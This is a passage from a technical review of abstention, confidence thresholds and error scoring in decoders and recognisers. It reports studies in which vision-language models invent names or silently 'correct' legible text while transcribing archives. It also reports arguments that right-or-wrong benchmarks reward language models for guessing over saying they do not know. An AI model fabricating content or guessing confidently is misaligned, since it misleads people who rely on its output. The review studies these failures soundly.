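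Rabanser and Papernot attribute the gap to five sources: labels that the input doesn't determine, a model too weak for the task, a score that ranks answers badly, too little test data, and a remainder for imperfect training and changed conditions. The list is a useful checklist, but their formula, an upper bound on the gap, doesn't measure how much each source contributes. As printed, the bound can fail. If every input has a 10% chance of belonging to class 1 and the classifier always answers "class 1", the gap at 10% coverage is 0.9, while the terms for noisy labels, weak models and bad ranking add up to 0.1. The bound holds if the model's weakness is measured against the best possible classifier, but the first two terms then add up to the whole selective risk. That risk is never smaller than the gap, so the bound would hold without the ranking term.

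Their experiments on calibration don't depend on the formula. They trained three networks of different sizes on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and applied temperature scaling, which divides all of a network's raw scores by one constant before converting them into probabilities. Calibration improved for all three, but the gap barely changed. Temperature scaling can change the order of the answers somewhat, but only when there are more than two classes. In the earlier example, a temperature of one half changes the answers' probabilities from 0.50 and 0.40 to 0.51 and 0.84, because the first answer has one strong alternative and the second has twelve weak ones. Such reversals evidently didn't help much. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the gap most.

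Rabanser and Papernot tested classifiers under changed conditions using two datasets. CIFAR-10-C applies artificial corruptions to photographs at five severity levels, and Camelyon17 is a cancer-detection task whose test images come from a different hospital than the training images. The accuracy curve fell farther below its ideal as the corruption became more severe, and it was also clearly below its ideal on images from the new hospital. Rabanser and Papernot describe the classifiers as becoming "over-confidently wrong".

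Some of that growth would occur even if the score had not become worse at ranking. For a score that accepts answers at random, the gap averages −a ln a over all coverages, where a is the classifier's accuracy. That is 0.05 at 95% accuracy and 0.25 at 70%, a fivefold increase caused only by the classifier's additional errors. A plot of the gap against severity should therefore include this value. If the two curves converge, the score is losing its ability to rank.

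A small gap doesn't prove that a deployed threshold is safe, because the gap compares classifiers at equal coverage, which means resetting the threshold at each severity. If corruption pushes every score above 0.8 but every correct prediction still scores higher than every wrong one, the gap is zero, yet a fixed threshold of 0.8 accepts every prediction.

### Neural channel decoders under small shifts

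Even light corruption can fall outside what a decoder has learned. Lei, Jalali and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations*, tested ECCT and its successor CrossMPT on two polar codes and two low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes, with 49 to 128 bits per block. After the usual channel noise, they added a shift whose length was at most a thousandth of the received signal's. They compared random shifts, a single fixed shift optimised to harm many blocks, and shifts optimised for each block separately.

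The largest loss was on the 49-bit LDPC code at a signal-to-noise ratio of 6 dB. CrossMPT normally got one block in 50,000 wrong. With the fixed shift it got one in 640 wrong, and with individually optimised shifts one in 26, nearly 2,000 times the original rate. The fixed shift is more worrying for ordinary use, because steady interference or a hardware fault could add the same pattern to every block without an attacker.

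Lei and colleagues then optimised shifts against ECCT on the 121-bit LDPC code and applied them to other decoders. Two of these use belief propagation, a designed method in which bits and parity checks repeatedly exchange probabilities. Sum-product is the standard version and min-sum a cheaper approximation. The table gives the number of blocks per wrong block at 6 dB:

| Decoder | No shift | Random shift | Shift optimised against ECCT |
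|---|---|---|---|
| ECCT | 11,000 | 3,600 | 17 |
| CrossMPT | 17,000 | 3,800 | 55 |
| Min-sum | 2,000 | 1,900 | 1,300 |
| Sum-product | 15,000 | 14,000 | 10,000 |

CrossMPT is slightly better than sum-product belief propagation without a shift, but about 180 times worse with one. The comparison favours belief propagation because nobody optimised the shifts against it. But nobody optimised them against CrossMPT either, and it failed almost as badly as ECCT.

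The results for random shifts cast doubt on the exact numbers. For the 49-bit code, a random shift of the stated size is equivalent to raising the noise variance by about five parts in a million. That can't change any decoder's error rate by more than about 1 in 80,000, yet CrossMPT's reportedly rose from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 9,800. Either the clean baseline or the size of the shift probably differs from the description. Comparing optimised shifts with random ones avoids the doubtful baseline, and the error rate is still nearly 400 times as high under optimised shifts.

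One possible cause is that both networks receive magnitudes and parity-check results instead of signed values. When a received value is almost zero, a tiny shift can change its sign. The magnitude hardly changes, but every check that includes the bit is reversed. By the same arithmetic, about 8% of blocks of the 49-bit code contain a value close enough to zero for its sign to change this way. Lei and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

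They also counted only wrong blocks, so their results don't show how many errors a parity check on the output would have caught. Counting invalid words and wrong codewords separately in the same test would give that number.

### Checking the noise model as well as the answer

A quantum decoder's confidence depends on assumed fault probabilities, but the actual probabilities change while the machine runs. Hoyt, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoder Model Compatibility Provides Information beyond the Logical Gap*, use a second number, W, alongside the logical gap to detect when the assumptions no longer fit. The gap compares how unlikely two opposite explanations are under the assumed probabilities, while W measures how unlikely the preferred one is. A large W means that even the preferred explanation requires faults that are very unlikely under those assumptions.

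An invented example shows how W can help. Suppose a run has 100 places where a fault can occur. Each fault has a probability of 1% in calm runs and 10% in noisy ones, one run in ten is noisy, and the decoder always assumes 1%. The decoder must choose between one fault and two in one run, and between eight and nine in another. Its confidence is 99% in both because the difference is one fault each time. But a run with at least eight faults is almost certainly noisy, and in a noisy run each additional fault makes an explanation only nine times less likely, so the correct confidence in the second run is 90%.

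If the noise model is exactly right, W adds nothing to an exactly calculated gap. If the model is wrong, W helps only where the mistake affects the two competing explanations differently. Hoyt and colleagues rank runs by

$$S = 1 - F_\Delta + \alpha F_W$$

and discard the highest values first. F_Δ and F_W are the percentiles of the gap and of W, as fractions, in reference data. They chose the weight α on earlier data and kept it fixed for the test.

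The experiments ran repetition codes on two IBM processors over about a month, with 163 code placements and roughly 305 million test runs. The noise was very unstable. In the most extreme recording, the share of parity checks that signalled a change ranged from 8.9% to 34.5%. Under the decoder's noise model, 1% of runs should exceed a certain value of W, but 25.7% did.

When 15% of runs were discarded, using W and the gap together to choose them left 10.6% fewer errors among the remaining runs than using the gap alone for the distance-7 code, and 28.8% fewer for distance 9. On Google's data from a distance-5 surface code, the reduction was 75.4% with 90% of runs discarded. Its 95% interval is wide, from 50.8% to 100%, presumably because few errors were left to count.

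The gains on IBM's machines are moderate, but W takes almost no extra computation, since a decoder that computes the gap has already computed W. An engineer can also use W to detect a change in conditions without knowing the right answers, by tracking the share of inputs whose W is above the model's own 99th percentile. If that share rises well above 1%, the conditions no longer match those under which the threshold was set.

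### What theory guarantees when inputs change arbitrarily

Testing can't cover every kind of corruption, so theorists have asked what can be guaranteed about a learner without knowing how its inputs will change. Nothing can be guaranteed if the learner must always answer. Two rules that agree on every recording from a quiet room may disagree on every recording from a factory, and no number of quiet recordings will show which rule is right. In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) make this point about systems that imitate an expert's actions.

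A learner that may abstain can limit its mistakes by never answering. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) therefore requires that it seldom abstain on inputs like those in training. *Beyond Perturbations* (2020) introduced the standard version of this requirement, called PQ learning. The learner receives n labelled examples from the training distribution P and n unlabelled examples from a new distribution Q, which an adversary may choose. It returns a classifier and a set of inputs on which to answer. It must make few mistakes when it answers on inputs from Q, and it must abstain on few inputs from P. PQ learning doesn't limit abstentions on Q, because if Q has nothing in common with P, the learner should abstain on every input from Q.

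*Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) summarises the resulting guarantee as an error rate on Q of about √(d/n), up to logarithmic factors. Here n is the number of examples and d is the VC dimension of the class of possible rules, meaning the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. With d = 10 and n = 100,000, the formula gives about 1%. The unlabelled examples from Q are provably necessary, so a decoder needs damaged inputs collected from the place of use, but nobody has to transcribe them.

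Guarantees of this kind may not provide a fast way to compute the answer. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) gives an algorithm for PQ learning, but its guarantee holds only if polynomials closely bound the true rule from above and below, which is a real restriction on the rule.

Goel and colleagues extend the idea to sequences of actions. Their method compares the main policy with a small set of others that fit the training data equally well, and stops at the first disagreement. This resembles using agreement between networks as a confidence score, but the method uses unlabelled data from the new setting to choose comparison policies that are likely to disagree before the main policy goes wrong.

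### Clean and injected inputs in one stream

PQ learning assumes a clean training set. A decoder that keeps learning in use may receive normal and hostile inputs in one stream. The sequential model has T rounds, and in each round:

1. An adversary decides whether the round is clean or injected.
2. A clean input comes at random from a fixed distribution. The adversary chooses an injected input freely.
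3. The learner answers 0 or 1, or abstains, without knowing which kind of input it has.
4. The learner sees the right label, which a fixed rule determines for both kinds of input.

Mistakes count in every round, but abstentions count only in clean rounds. With c_t = 0 for a clean round and ⊥ for abstention, the two totals are

$$M = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}[\hat y_t \neq \bot,\ \hat y_t \neq y_t], \qquad A = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}[c_t = 0,\ \hat y_t = \bot].$$

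Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, explain why abstaining on injected inputs must carry no penalty. Otherwise, an adversary who injects half the inputs could force a number of errors proportional to T, even for very simple classes of rules.

Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, prove the strongest bounds so far. In the table, O(·) omits constant factors, and α is a number from 0 up to 1 that the designer chooses:

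| Clean distribution | Adversary | Mistakes | Expected clean abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| known | reacts to the learner | O(d log T) | at most 2 |
| unknown | fixes its inputs in advance | O(T^α) | O(d T^(1−α)) |
| unknown, linear rules with p features | reacts to the learner | O(T^α + p⁵ log⁵ T) | O(p⁵ T^(1−α) log⁵ T) |

When the learner knows the clean distribution, it keeps a list of all the rules that remain possible and a number Θ that measures how much these rules can still disagree on clean inputs. For each new input, it calculates what Θ would become under either label. If both labels would leave Θ above three quarters of its present value, it abstains. Otherwise it gives the answer with the larger Θ, so a mistake always cuts Θ by at least a quarter. Θ starts at no more than (1 + β)ᵈ, where β is a setting, and can't fall below 1. After M mistakes,

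$$1 \le \left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^{M} (1+\beta)^{d}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad M \le \frac{d\,\log(1+\beta)}{\log(4/3)}.$$

The learner abstains on a clean input with probability at most 2/β. Setting β = T gives the first row of the table. With d = 10 and a million rounds, the learner makes at most 480 mistakes, no matter how many inputs the adversary injects.

The problem is much harder when the learner doesn't know the clean distribution. Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, prove that mistakes and clean abstentions then add up to at least a constant times √T, even when d is 1. They split the stream into about √T blocks, each with its own distribution, and choose one at random to be the clean block. The learner can't tell which block is clean, so an abstention counts against it with probability about 1/√T. In every block, one rare input has a different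 label from the others, and there is a good chance that it never appears. Until it does, any answer is wrong with probability about 1/√T. Every round therefore adds about 1/√T to the expected total, whether the learner answers or abstains.

Yu and Blanchard gave the first method for every class of finite VC dimension d, with a combined error of about T^(3/4) over T rounds. Blanchard and colleagues reduce this to √(dT) and prove that no method can improve on that by more than a constant factor. The constants matter in practice because they leave a wide gap between the two bounds. With d = 10 and a million rounds, their balanced setting guarantees at most about 21,500 mistakes, while their lower bound shows only that the expected combined error is at least about three.

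### How far this is from deployed decoders

These theorems show that abstention makes learning possible where forced output can't work, but they don't provide guarantees for any decoder now in use. A neural network's VC dimension d can easily exceed T, the number of inputs it will ever see, and then d log T is larger than T. The algorithm for a known distribution must also calculate how often random inputs could still receive every possible labelling, which is impractical for large classes. For adversaries who react, the term p⁵ log⁵ T is about 16 million for two features and a million rounds, so the bound is uninformative at that scale unless the hidden constant is very small.

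A more basic obstacle is that the theory assumes a fixed rule determines the right label for every input. Under heavy corruption, different messages can produce the same received string, so no such rule exists. The theory covers unfamiliar inputs that still have a definite answer, such as clear speech in an unusual room. When corruption has destroyed the message, engineers still have to rely on posterior probabilities, code structure and the sweep. The theorems also concern yes-or-no labels that the learner receives afterwards, although Blanchard and colleagues have versions in which abstaining hides the label. A decoder of 64-bit messages usually gets no feedback on whether its output was right.

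### An adversary who targets abstention

An adversary may want the decoder to abstain, even though abstention on hostile inputs counts as harmless in the injection model. Anyone who can add enough noise can stop a correctly abstaining decoder from producing output, and no threshold prevents this. The sweep does show how much corruption it takes. Counting abstentions by source and time helps an operator notice that someone is causing them, and limiting retries keeps the fallback from being overwhelmed.

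An attacker may have the opposite aim, a wrong answer with a high score. A sweep with random corruption doesn't measure this risk, because random noise would almost never produce the shifts that hurt the neural channel decoders most. A test against deliberate interference has to search for the worst input within a stated limit and count confident errors separately from abstentions. A check like W may catch inputs that look unusual under the noise model, but probably not changes as small as a thousandth of the signal.

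The adversary can also be the operator. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) shows that someone can manipulate a model's uncertainty to hide errors or deny service while its accuracy stays high. For example, a company could refuse certain customers and blame low confidence. The thesis proposes calibration audits combined with verifiable inference, which proves that the answers came from the model the auditor examined. An audit has to include the answers that the decoder withheld. If withheld answers with a confidence score of 0.6 would have been right 95% of the time, the stated reason for abstaining is false, either because the uncertainty isn't genuine or because the score is badly calibrated.

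## Scoring outputs that are almost right

The corruption sweep counts every output as right, withheld or wrong. Under heavy corruption, many outputs differ from the true message by only a few bits, letters or words. A decoder that always answers can look excellent or useless, depending on how the score treats these near misses.

### Bit accuracy and exact match

Per-symbol scores give credit for each correct part of a message. Bit accuracy is the share of bits the decoder gets right. Word error rate is also a per-symbol score, and character error rate is the same calculation on characters. Whole-message scores give credit only if the whole message is right. Exact match is the share of messages with no errors, and block error rate is the share with at least one.

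If a decoder gets each bit right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, a 100-bit message is fully right with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. Getting 99% of such messages fully right would take a bit accuracy of 99.99%.

If bit errors aren't independent, the same bit accuracy can go with almost any exact-match rate. A decoder that gets exactly one bit wrong in every 100-bit message has a bit accuracy of 99% but never returns a correct message. A decoder that returns 98% of messages perfectly and random bits for the rest also has a bit accuracy of 99%. Real errors often cluster in this way. The PixelSeal watermark had 98.8% of its 256 bits correct. Independent errors would give it an exact-match rate of 4.5%, but the rate in the benchmark was 31.8%.

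Forced output also scores higher than abstention on bit accuracy. Suppose half of a decoder's inputs are readable and the other half are pure noise. A decoder that always answers gets half the bits right on the noise by chance, so its bit accuracy is 75%. One that abstains on the noise scores 50% if missing bits count as wrong. Both deliver the same number of right messages, apart from a negligible number of lucky guesses, but the first also delivers a wrong message for almost every noisy input.

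### Three kinds of near miss

The usefulness of a nearly correct output depends on the kind of error. Readers can notice visible damage and often have enough of the output left to repair it. When an output is plausible but wrong, such as one with a changed digit in a dose or an identifier, nothing in it shows the error. A harmless variation has the same meaning as the original.

Edit distance, the number of changes behind the character error rate, doesn't separate the three. Suppose the true message is "Give 1.5 mg at night", which has 20 characters and five words:

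| Output | Character error rate | Word error rate | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Give 15 mg at night" | 5% | 20% | tenfold overdose |
| "G#ve 1.5 mg at n##ht" | 15% | 40% | reader can repair it |
| "Give 1.5 milligrams at night" | 40% | 20% | none |
| nothing | 100% | 100% | reader has to ask |

The output with the overdose has the lowest character error rate of the four, and the empty output has the highest. Exact match is no more useful, because it counts all four as failures.

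Errors in numbers are especially hard to notice. *BER-Driven Semantic Resilience and Receiver-Side Recovery for Text Communication* (Beritelli and colleagues, 2026) warns that small bit errors can change numbers, negations or commands while the text stays very similar. In seven-bit ASCII, a standard code for text, four of the seven possible single-bit errors turn the digit 1 into another digit (0, 3, 5 or 9). A flipped bit in a long word usually produces a misspelling, which a reader notices, but almost any string of digits is a possible number. A check digit, like the one on payment cards, makes every single-digit error detectable.

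### Invented text in the Uruguayan archives

Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026), in *When Low CER is Not Enough*, compared four traditional character recognisers and 13 vision-language models, which process images and text together. One of these models ran in two modes. The test set was 175 pages from Uruguay's Berrutti archive, a microfilm collection, mostly of typewritten government documents from the military dictatorship of 1973–1985. Researchers use the archive to investigate human rights abuses. The scans are purely black and white, with heavy noise.

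| System | Type | Median character error rate | Mean character error rate | Median word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6, reasoning mode | general vision-language model | 1.7% | 11.2% | 5.0% |
| Surya | document-reading vision-language model | 4.0% | 8.9% | 11.4% |
| docTR | traditional | 5.7% | 10.2% | 25.2% |
| Tesseract | traditional | 11.9% | 20.9% | 29.6% |

Gardella and colleagues say that vision-language models consistently had lower error rates. This is mostly true of the medians, but docTR's mean character error rate is lower than nine of the 14 results for vision-language models. Qwen's mean is more than six times its median because it failed badly on some pages. Completely missing a tenth of the pages would be enough to cause this gap.

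Invented text may barely affect the error rate, even though missing text shows up in it. When a region contained nothing readable, most of the models wrote plausible words, and different models wrote different ones, so the words probably came from what the models had learned about language, not from the image. Models that accepted a prompt had been instructed not to invent text and to write "[ilegible]" where they couldn't read it. Some models also added names to lists of people or replaced a person or country with another, often where the original was perfectly legible.

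At Qwen's median error rate, a page of 2,000 characters has 34 wrong ones. Two invented names of 15 letters each would total 30 characters. They would harm a reader looking for a missing person much more than 34 scattered misspellings would, but the score would be about the same.

Gardella and colleagues give examples of invented text but don't count them, so their study shows that invented text can occur alongside low error rates, but not how often. They propose marking the names, dates and identifiers in each test document and scoring these separately. This would provide a count if the score also penalised names that appear only in the output.

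### Transcribing or silently correcting

Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, measured a related behaviour under controlled conditions. They took 1,455 one-page texts in English, Chinese and Korean and altered about 5% of the characters in three ways:

- Scrambling shuffles the letters inside a word, so "standard" might become "sdanartd". (They didn't use this for Chinese.)
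- Random substitution replaces all the letters of a word.
- Visual substitution uses similar-looking letters, as in "stsndord".

They then printed the altered text clearly and asked 15 systems to transcribe it. Unlike the hidden characters in KIE-HVQA, every character was legible, so a faithful reader could reproduce the page exactly. On English pages, the alterations raised word error rates by at most 0.7 percentage points for two traditional recognisers, 3.4 points for vision-language models specialised in reading documents and 6.9 points for general ones. The rise was at most 0.2 points for Google's Gemini 3 Flash, an exception among the general models.

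Lee and colleagues report that the model olmOCR rewrote 58.6% of scrambled words to their original form. But the categories in that calculation leave no room for correct transcriptions, so the figure must be a share of the errors. Multiplying it by the error rate on scrambled words gives the share of all scrambled words that each model silently corrected:

| Model | Errors on scrambled words | Share of those errors that restore the original | Scrambled words silently corrected |
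|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 | 10.4% | 46.4% | 4.8% |
| olmOCR | 4.8% | 58.6% | 2.8% |
| Qwen3-VL | 4.0% | 31.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.6% | 0% | 0% |

On pages with about 44 scrambled words each, InternVL3.5 corrects about two words per page and Qwen3-VL about one every two pages. This is much less often than the headline suggests, but often enough to matter in legal evidence.

Most of the additional errors aren't corrections. Scrambling raised Qwen3-VL's error rate on unaltered words from 0.4% to 2.9%, and these words so outnumber the altered ones that they account for about 90% of the model's additional errors. The rise in word error rate is therefore a poor measure of how often a model silently corrects, and the corrections have to be counted directly.

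In a separate test, the researchers asked Qwen3-VL to read one highlighted word per page. It restored the original for 4.9% of scrambled words and 6.0% of visually altered ones, but never for random strings, which resemble no word it could restore. Scrambled words of four to six letters were the most vulnerable, at 8 to 10%, and the model restored none with eight or more. Of the 20 restored words, 19 were in the quarter whose scrambling had changed the model's internal representation least. That is nearly a fifth of the words in this quarter. (The paper prints 4.66%, which is the share of all the words tested.)

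Telling the model to copy everything exactly helped only partly. With this instruction, scrambling raised Qwen3-VL's word error rate by 1.1 points instead of 2.0, but the error rate on unaltered pages increased from 0.29% to 0.66%.

Whether a silent correction counts as an error depends on the reference text. Changing "prbolem" to "problem" improves the output if the reference is what the writer meant, but is an undetected error if the reference is what was written. Lee and colleagues use the altered text as the reference, which suits archives and courts. A test of a note-taking app might reasonably use the intended text instead.

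### Word errors and similarity of meaning

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CL-SEC*, use a language model to correct text sent over a noisy radio channel. The sender removes spaces and punctuation and transmits the length of each word in a header. The receiver then works as follows:

1. A conventional channel decoder calculates the probability of each bit.
2. For each position, the software uses these probabilities to score every vocabulary word of the right length.
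3. If the best word's probability is below a threshold, the software replaces it with a mask.
4. A language model estimates from the surrounding words how likely each candidate is at the masked position.
5. The software multiplies the two probabilities for each candidate and chooses the word with the highest product.
6. A second language model restores the punctuation.

The fifth step applies Bayes' rule, with the language model as the prior. This works well when enough of the signal survives. In simulations with 150 passages and Gaussian noise at 2 dB, the system reduced the share of wrong bits from 1.4% to 0.009%.

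Results were much worse on a fading channel, where signal strength varies randomly from one transmission to the next. At an average of 1 dB, the system got 40.0% of words wrong, compared with 59.0% for the conventional decoder. But at 1.5 dB and above, its outputs scored over 90 out of 100 on BERTScore, which measures similarity of meaning by comparing a language model's representations of the words in two texts.

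These figures come from signal strengths half a decibel apart, but that difference probably doesn't explain much of the contrast. If most word errors come from transmissions that fade below a fixed level, the word error rate would still be about 37% at 1.5 dB. The BERTScore also covers the restored punctuation. A score of 90 doesn't mean that 90% of the meaning survived, because even unrelated English sentences can score above 80 unless the tester rescales the results.

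Wang and colleagues illustrate the danger with a corrector that uses only context. It turned a damaged "corrupted" into "encrypted", which fits the sentence but changes its meaning. It also changed "messages" to "signals", which may be harmless in conversation but not in a technical specification. Context alone barely helped in their simulations. On the fading channel, it lowered the word error rate from 46.7% to 46.1%, while combining context with the bit probabilities lowered the rate to 40.0%.

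The corrector leaves fewer errors than the conventional decoder, but they are harder to notice. It chooses every word from a vocabulary, so its errors are real words, whereas some of the conventional decoder's errors are visible, such as "syategs" for "systems". Wang and colleagues could reduce this problem by leaving the mask in place when even the combined probability is low. *Short Wins Long* (2025) describes another language-model corrector, which asks the sender to retransmit when it is uncertain about the meaning.

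### Points for silence

A score can reward abstention by giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for silence and −k for a wrong answer. If an answer is right with probability p, its expected score is p − k(1 − p). This is greater than zero when

$$p > \frac{k}{k+1}.$$

Forney's rule has the same threshold, with k in place of A. The table applies the score to the 31-bit code at a flip rate of 20%, using the lower bound of 87% right answers for the nearest-codeword decoder and counting the other 13% as wrong:

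| Penalty k | Answer only above | Nearest codeword | Radius 7 | Radius 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| 9 | 90% | −0.30 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| 30 | 96.8% | −3.03 | 0.42 | 0.52 |

With no penalty for a wrong message, the decoder that always answers scores highest. With a penalty of 3, the bounded-distance decoder is clearly better, and from a penalty of about 18 it's worth reducing its radius to 6. At a penalty of 9, a decoder that never answers would score 0 and beat the one that always does. The penalty should therefore reflect the harm a wrong message does in use.

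### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) apply this reasoning to language models. They asked one model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" traces part of the explanation to pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. If a fifth of the birthdays in that text appear only once, the paper expects the model to get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. It doesn't consider such errors inevitable, because a system could answer from a fixed database and otherwise say "I don't know".

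The other part explains why later training doesn't remove the guesses. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, which is the score above with k = 0. A model that guesses when unsure will outscore an otherwise identical one that answers "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gives partial credit, but its grading scale may still rate "I don't know" below a flawed answer. Developers who optimise for these benchmarks would therefore favour models that guess.

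They argue that adding more tests for invented answers won't change this as long as the main benchmarks reward guessing. They propose adding a confidence target t to the instructions of existing tests, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. A target of 75% gives a penalty of 3 (the paper prints 2, which doesn't match its formula). When the target is stated, the same model can answer freely if it is low and cautiously if it is high. Vempala calls this goal behavioural calibration in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about the paper he co-wrote.

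*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) agrees about the incentive but adds another cause. Developers often train language models with a reward model, which scores answers according to learned human preferences. If the reward model favours detailed and confident answers over accurate ones, training will encourage models to make things up, and changing the benchmarks alone might achieve little.

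Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, also object to tests that force an answer, but when checking scientific claims they treat endorsing an unsupported claim as worse than rejecting a supported one. With penalties of 9 and 3 for these errors, for example, a system should endorse a claim only if it is more than 90% likely to be true, reject it only if it is less than 25% likely, and otherwise abstain. Their loss assigns zero to abstention, so a system could minimise it by never answering. They avoid this by comparing error rates at a given coverage.

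Kalai and colleagues show an incentive but don't measure its effect, which is the main weakness of their argument. Vempala himself describes the work as "entirely theoretical". A direct test would be to train two copies of a model that differ only in the penalty for wrong answers, then compare how often each invents something. A penalty also can't help much if the model is about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones.

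The incentive to guess also depends on how easy it is to guess right. A blind guess earns 0.25 points on average on a four-option question, but only about 0.003 on a birthday and practically nothing on a 64-bit message. So when the input is pure noise, right-or-wrong grading barely rewards guessing a long message over abstaining. Bit accuracy gives a blind guess at the same message half the points on average, so it encourages forced output much more strongly than the grading that Kalai and colleagues criticise.

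### Partial credit

The penalty rule extends to near misses if they receive their own score, a. Let p be the probability that the answer is right, m that it is a near miss and w that it is wrong in some other way. Answering is worthwhile when

$$p + a\,m - k\,w > 0.$$

Suppose these probabilities are 50%, 40% and 10%, and the penalty k is 3. The best choice then depends on the kind of near miss:

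| Near miss | Score a | Expected score | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| harmless variation | 1 | 0.6 | answer |
| visibly damaged | 0.5 | 0.4 | answer |
| plausible but wrong | −3 | −1.0 | abstain |

A single partial-credit value for all near misses would hide this difference. The score also has to apply to the unit people use. Suppose a decoder is 99% sure of each digit in a 16-digit account number, and the penalty for an error is 9. If each digit is scored separately, the decoder should output all 16, because 99% is above the threshold of 90%. But if the errors are independent, the whole number is right only 85% of the time, so with the same penalty for a wrong number, the decoder should abstain.

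The case for partial credit is that a person or a later stage can often repair the output. TrustMark's network can misread up to five bits and the BCH code behind it will correct them, so bit accuracy is a sensible measure for the network, though not for the whole system. Repair is easier when the damage is marked. The 31-bit code can fill in up to 14 missing bits if their positions are known, but it is guaranteed to correct only seven flipped bits in unknown positions. For the same reason, a marked gap in a transcript is worth more than a guess that is probably wrong.

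The argument against partial credit is that nobody may be able to tell which part of the output is wrong. If a 16-digit number without a check digit has exactly one wrong digit, there are 144 possible corrections and no way to tell from the number which is right. An archivist who knows that 34 of the 2,000 characters on a page are wrong still has to compare all 2,000 with the scan. A language model working only from the transcript can't safely fix the errors either, because an invented name already reads like a real one. Partial credit makes sense when the errors are visible or a later stage can locate them. Otherwise, a near miss should score the same as any other wrong answer.

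## Choosing between silence, a fallback and a degraded answer

The scores so far gave silence a fixed value of zero. In practice, the harm from silence depends on what happens next. A word missing from a live broadcast cannot be recovered, while a quantum computer can discard a badly prepared state and make another.

### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow, who studied machines that read printed characters, worked out the best rule for this choice in 1957 and analysed it further in 1970. Let a right answer cost nothing, a silence cost c and an error cost L. An answer that is wrong with probability e then costs eL on average, so the decoder should answer only when

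$$e < \frac{c}{L}.$$

If an error is ten times as bad as a silence, the decoder should answer when the risk of error is below 10%. The penalty rule for scores is the same rule expressed in points, because silence scores 1 point less than a right answer and an error scores 1 + k points less.

Applying the rule requires a probability for every answer, but comparing two finished decoders takes only their outcome rates:

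| Decoder | Right | Silent | Wrong | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced | 90% | 0% | 10% | 0.10L |
| Abstaining | 80% | 18% | 2% | 0.18c + 0.02L |

The abstaining decoder has the lower expected loss when 0.08L is greater than 0.18c, that is, when the loss from an error is more than 2.25 times the loss from a silence. If the two decoders are the same network with and without a confidence threshold, then of every 18 answers the threshold withholds, ten would have been right and eight wrong. The break-even ratio of 2.25 is the reciprocal of this error rate, 8/18 or about 44%.

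Withholding all 18 answers may be too cautious. Suppose an error carries a loss of 3c, so the error-rate limit is 33%, and the withheld answers fall into two equal groups with error rates of 20% and 69%. The average loss per input is 0.30c for the forced decoder, 0.24c if both groups are withheld, and 0.20c if only the 69% group is withheld.

Near misses change the break-even point. Suppose that six of the forced decoder's ten errors and one of the abstaining decoder's two are near misses, each costing a times as much as an ordinary error. The abstaining decoder is then cheaper when L/c is greater than 0.18/(0.03 + 0.05a):

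| Cost of a near miss | Abstaining is cheaper if an error costs more than |
|---|---|
| nothing | 6 silences |
| half an error | 3.3 silences |
| a full error | 2.25 silences |
| two errors | 1.4 silences |

The last row may look odd, but a plausible wrong dose can easily do more harm than gibberish, which nobody acts on.

Silence costs nothing if the input carries no message. Let n be the probability that it carries none, and let e′ be the probability that the answer is wrong if there is a message. If a false acceptance costs as much as any other error, the decoder should answer only when

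$$e' < \frac{c}{L} - \frac{n}{1-n}.$$

If an error is twice as bad as missing speech, a 20% chance that nobody spoke lowers the acceptable risk of mistranscription from 50% to 25%. Once that chance reaches a third, the decoder should return nothing, however good the transcript looks.

### Asking for a repeat

When a decoder abstains, resending the message is often the response that uses the fewest resources. Suppose the abstaining decoder in the comparison can request one repeat, and noise damages the two copies independently. It is then right 94.4% of the time, wrong 2.4% and silent 3.2%. It now gives more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the forced decoder, but needs 18 extra transmissions per hundred messages.

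If the cause of the damage persists, as with a jammer or a broken microphone, a repeat will probably fail too. When the decoder returns nothing, the receiver can improve the chances of the next attempt by storing the first copy and adding the second to it. This doubles the signal-to-noise ratio if the noise in the two copies is equal and independent.

In *Semantic Communications*, Maric (2026) reviews systems that transmit the meaning of a message, or whatever the receiver needs for a task, instead of its exact bits. In some systems, an uncertain receiver can request selected features or a better version of the content. This partial retransmission can be shorter than the original message, but the request adds traffic and delay.

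### A slower decoder behind a fast one

A decoder can also hand its doubtful inputs to a better but slower one. Chongder (2026), in *Latency-Constrained Hardware-Aware Quantum Error Correction Co-Design with Adaptive Confidence-Gated Neural Decoding*, did this for the surface code. A small network decodes every run and passes it on to a matching decoder if the network's confidence is below a threshold. The results for distance 7, with 50,000 simulated runs per row, were:

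| Threshold | Runs passed on | Final answers right | Errors removed per 100 additional runs passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 99.04% | – |
| 0.60 | 0.36% | 99.21% | 47 |
| 0.70 | 0.77% | 99.35% | 35 |
| 0.80 | 1.46% | 99.49% | 21 |
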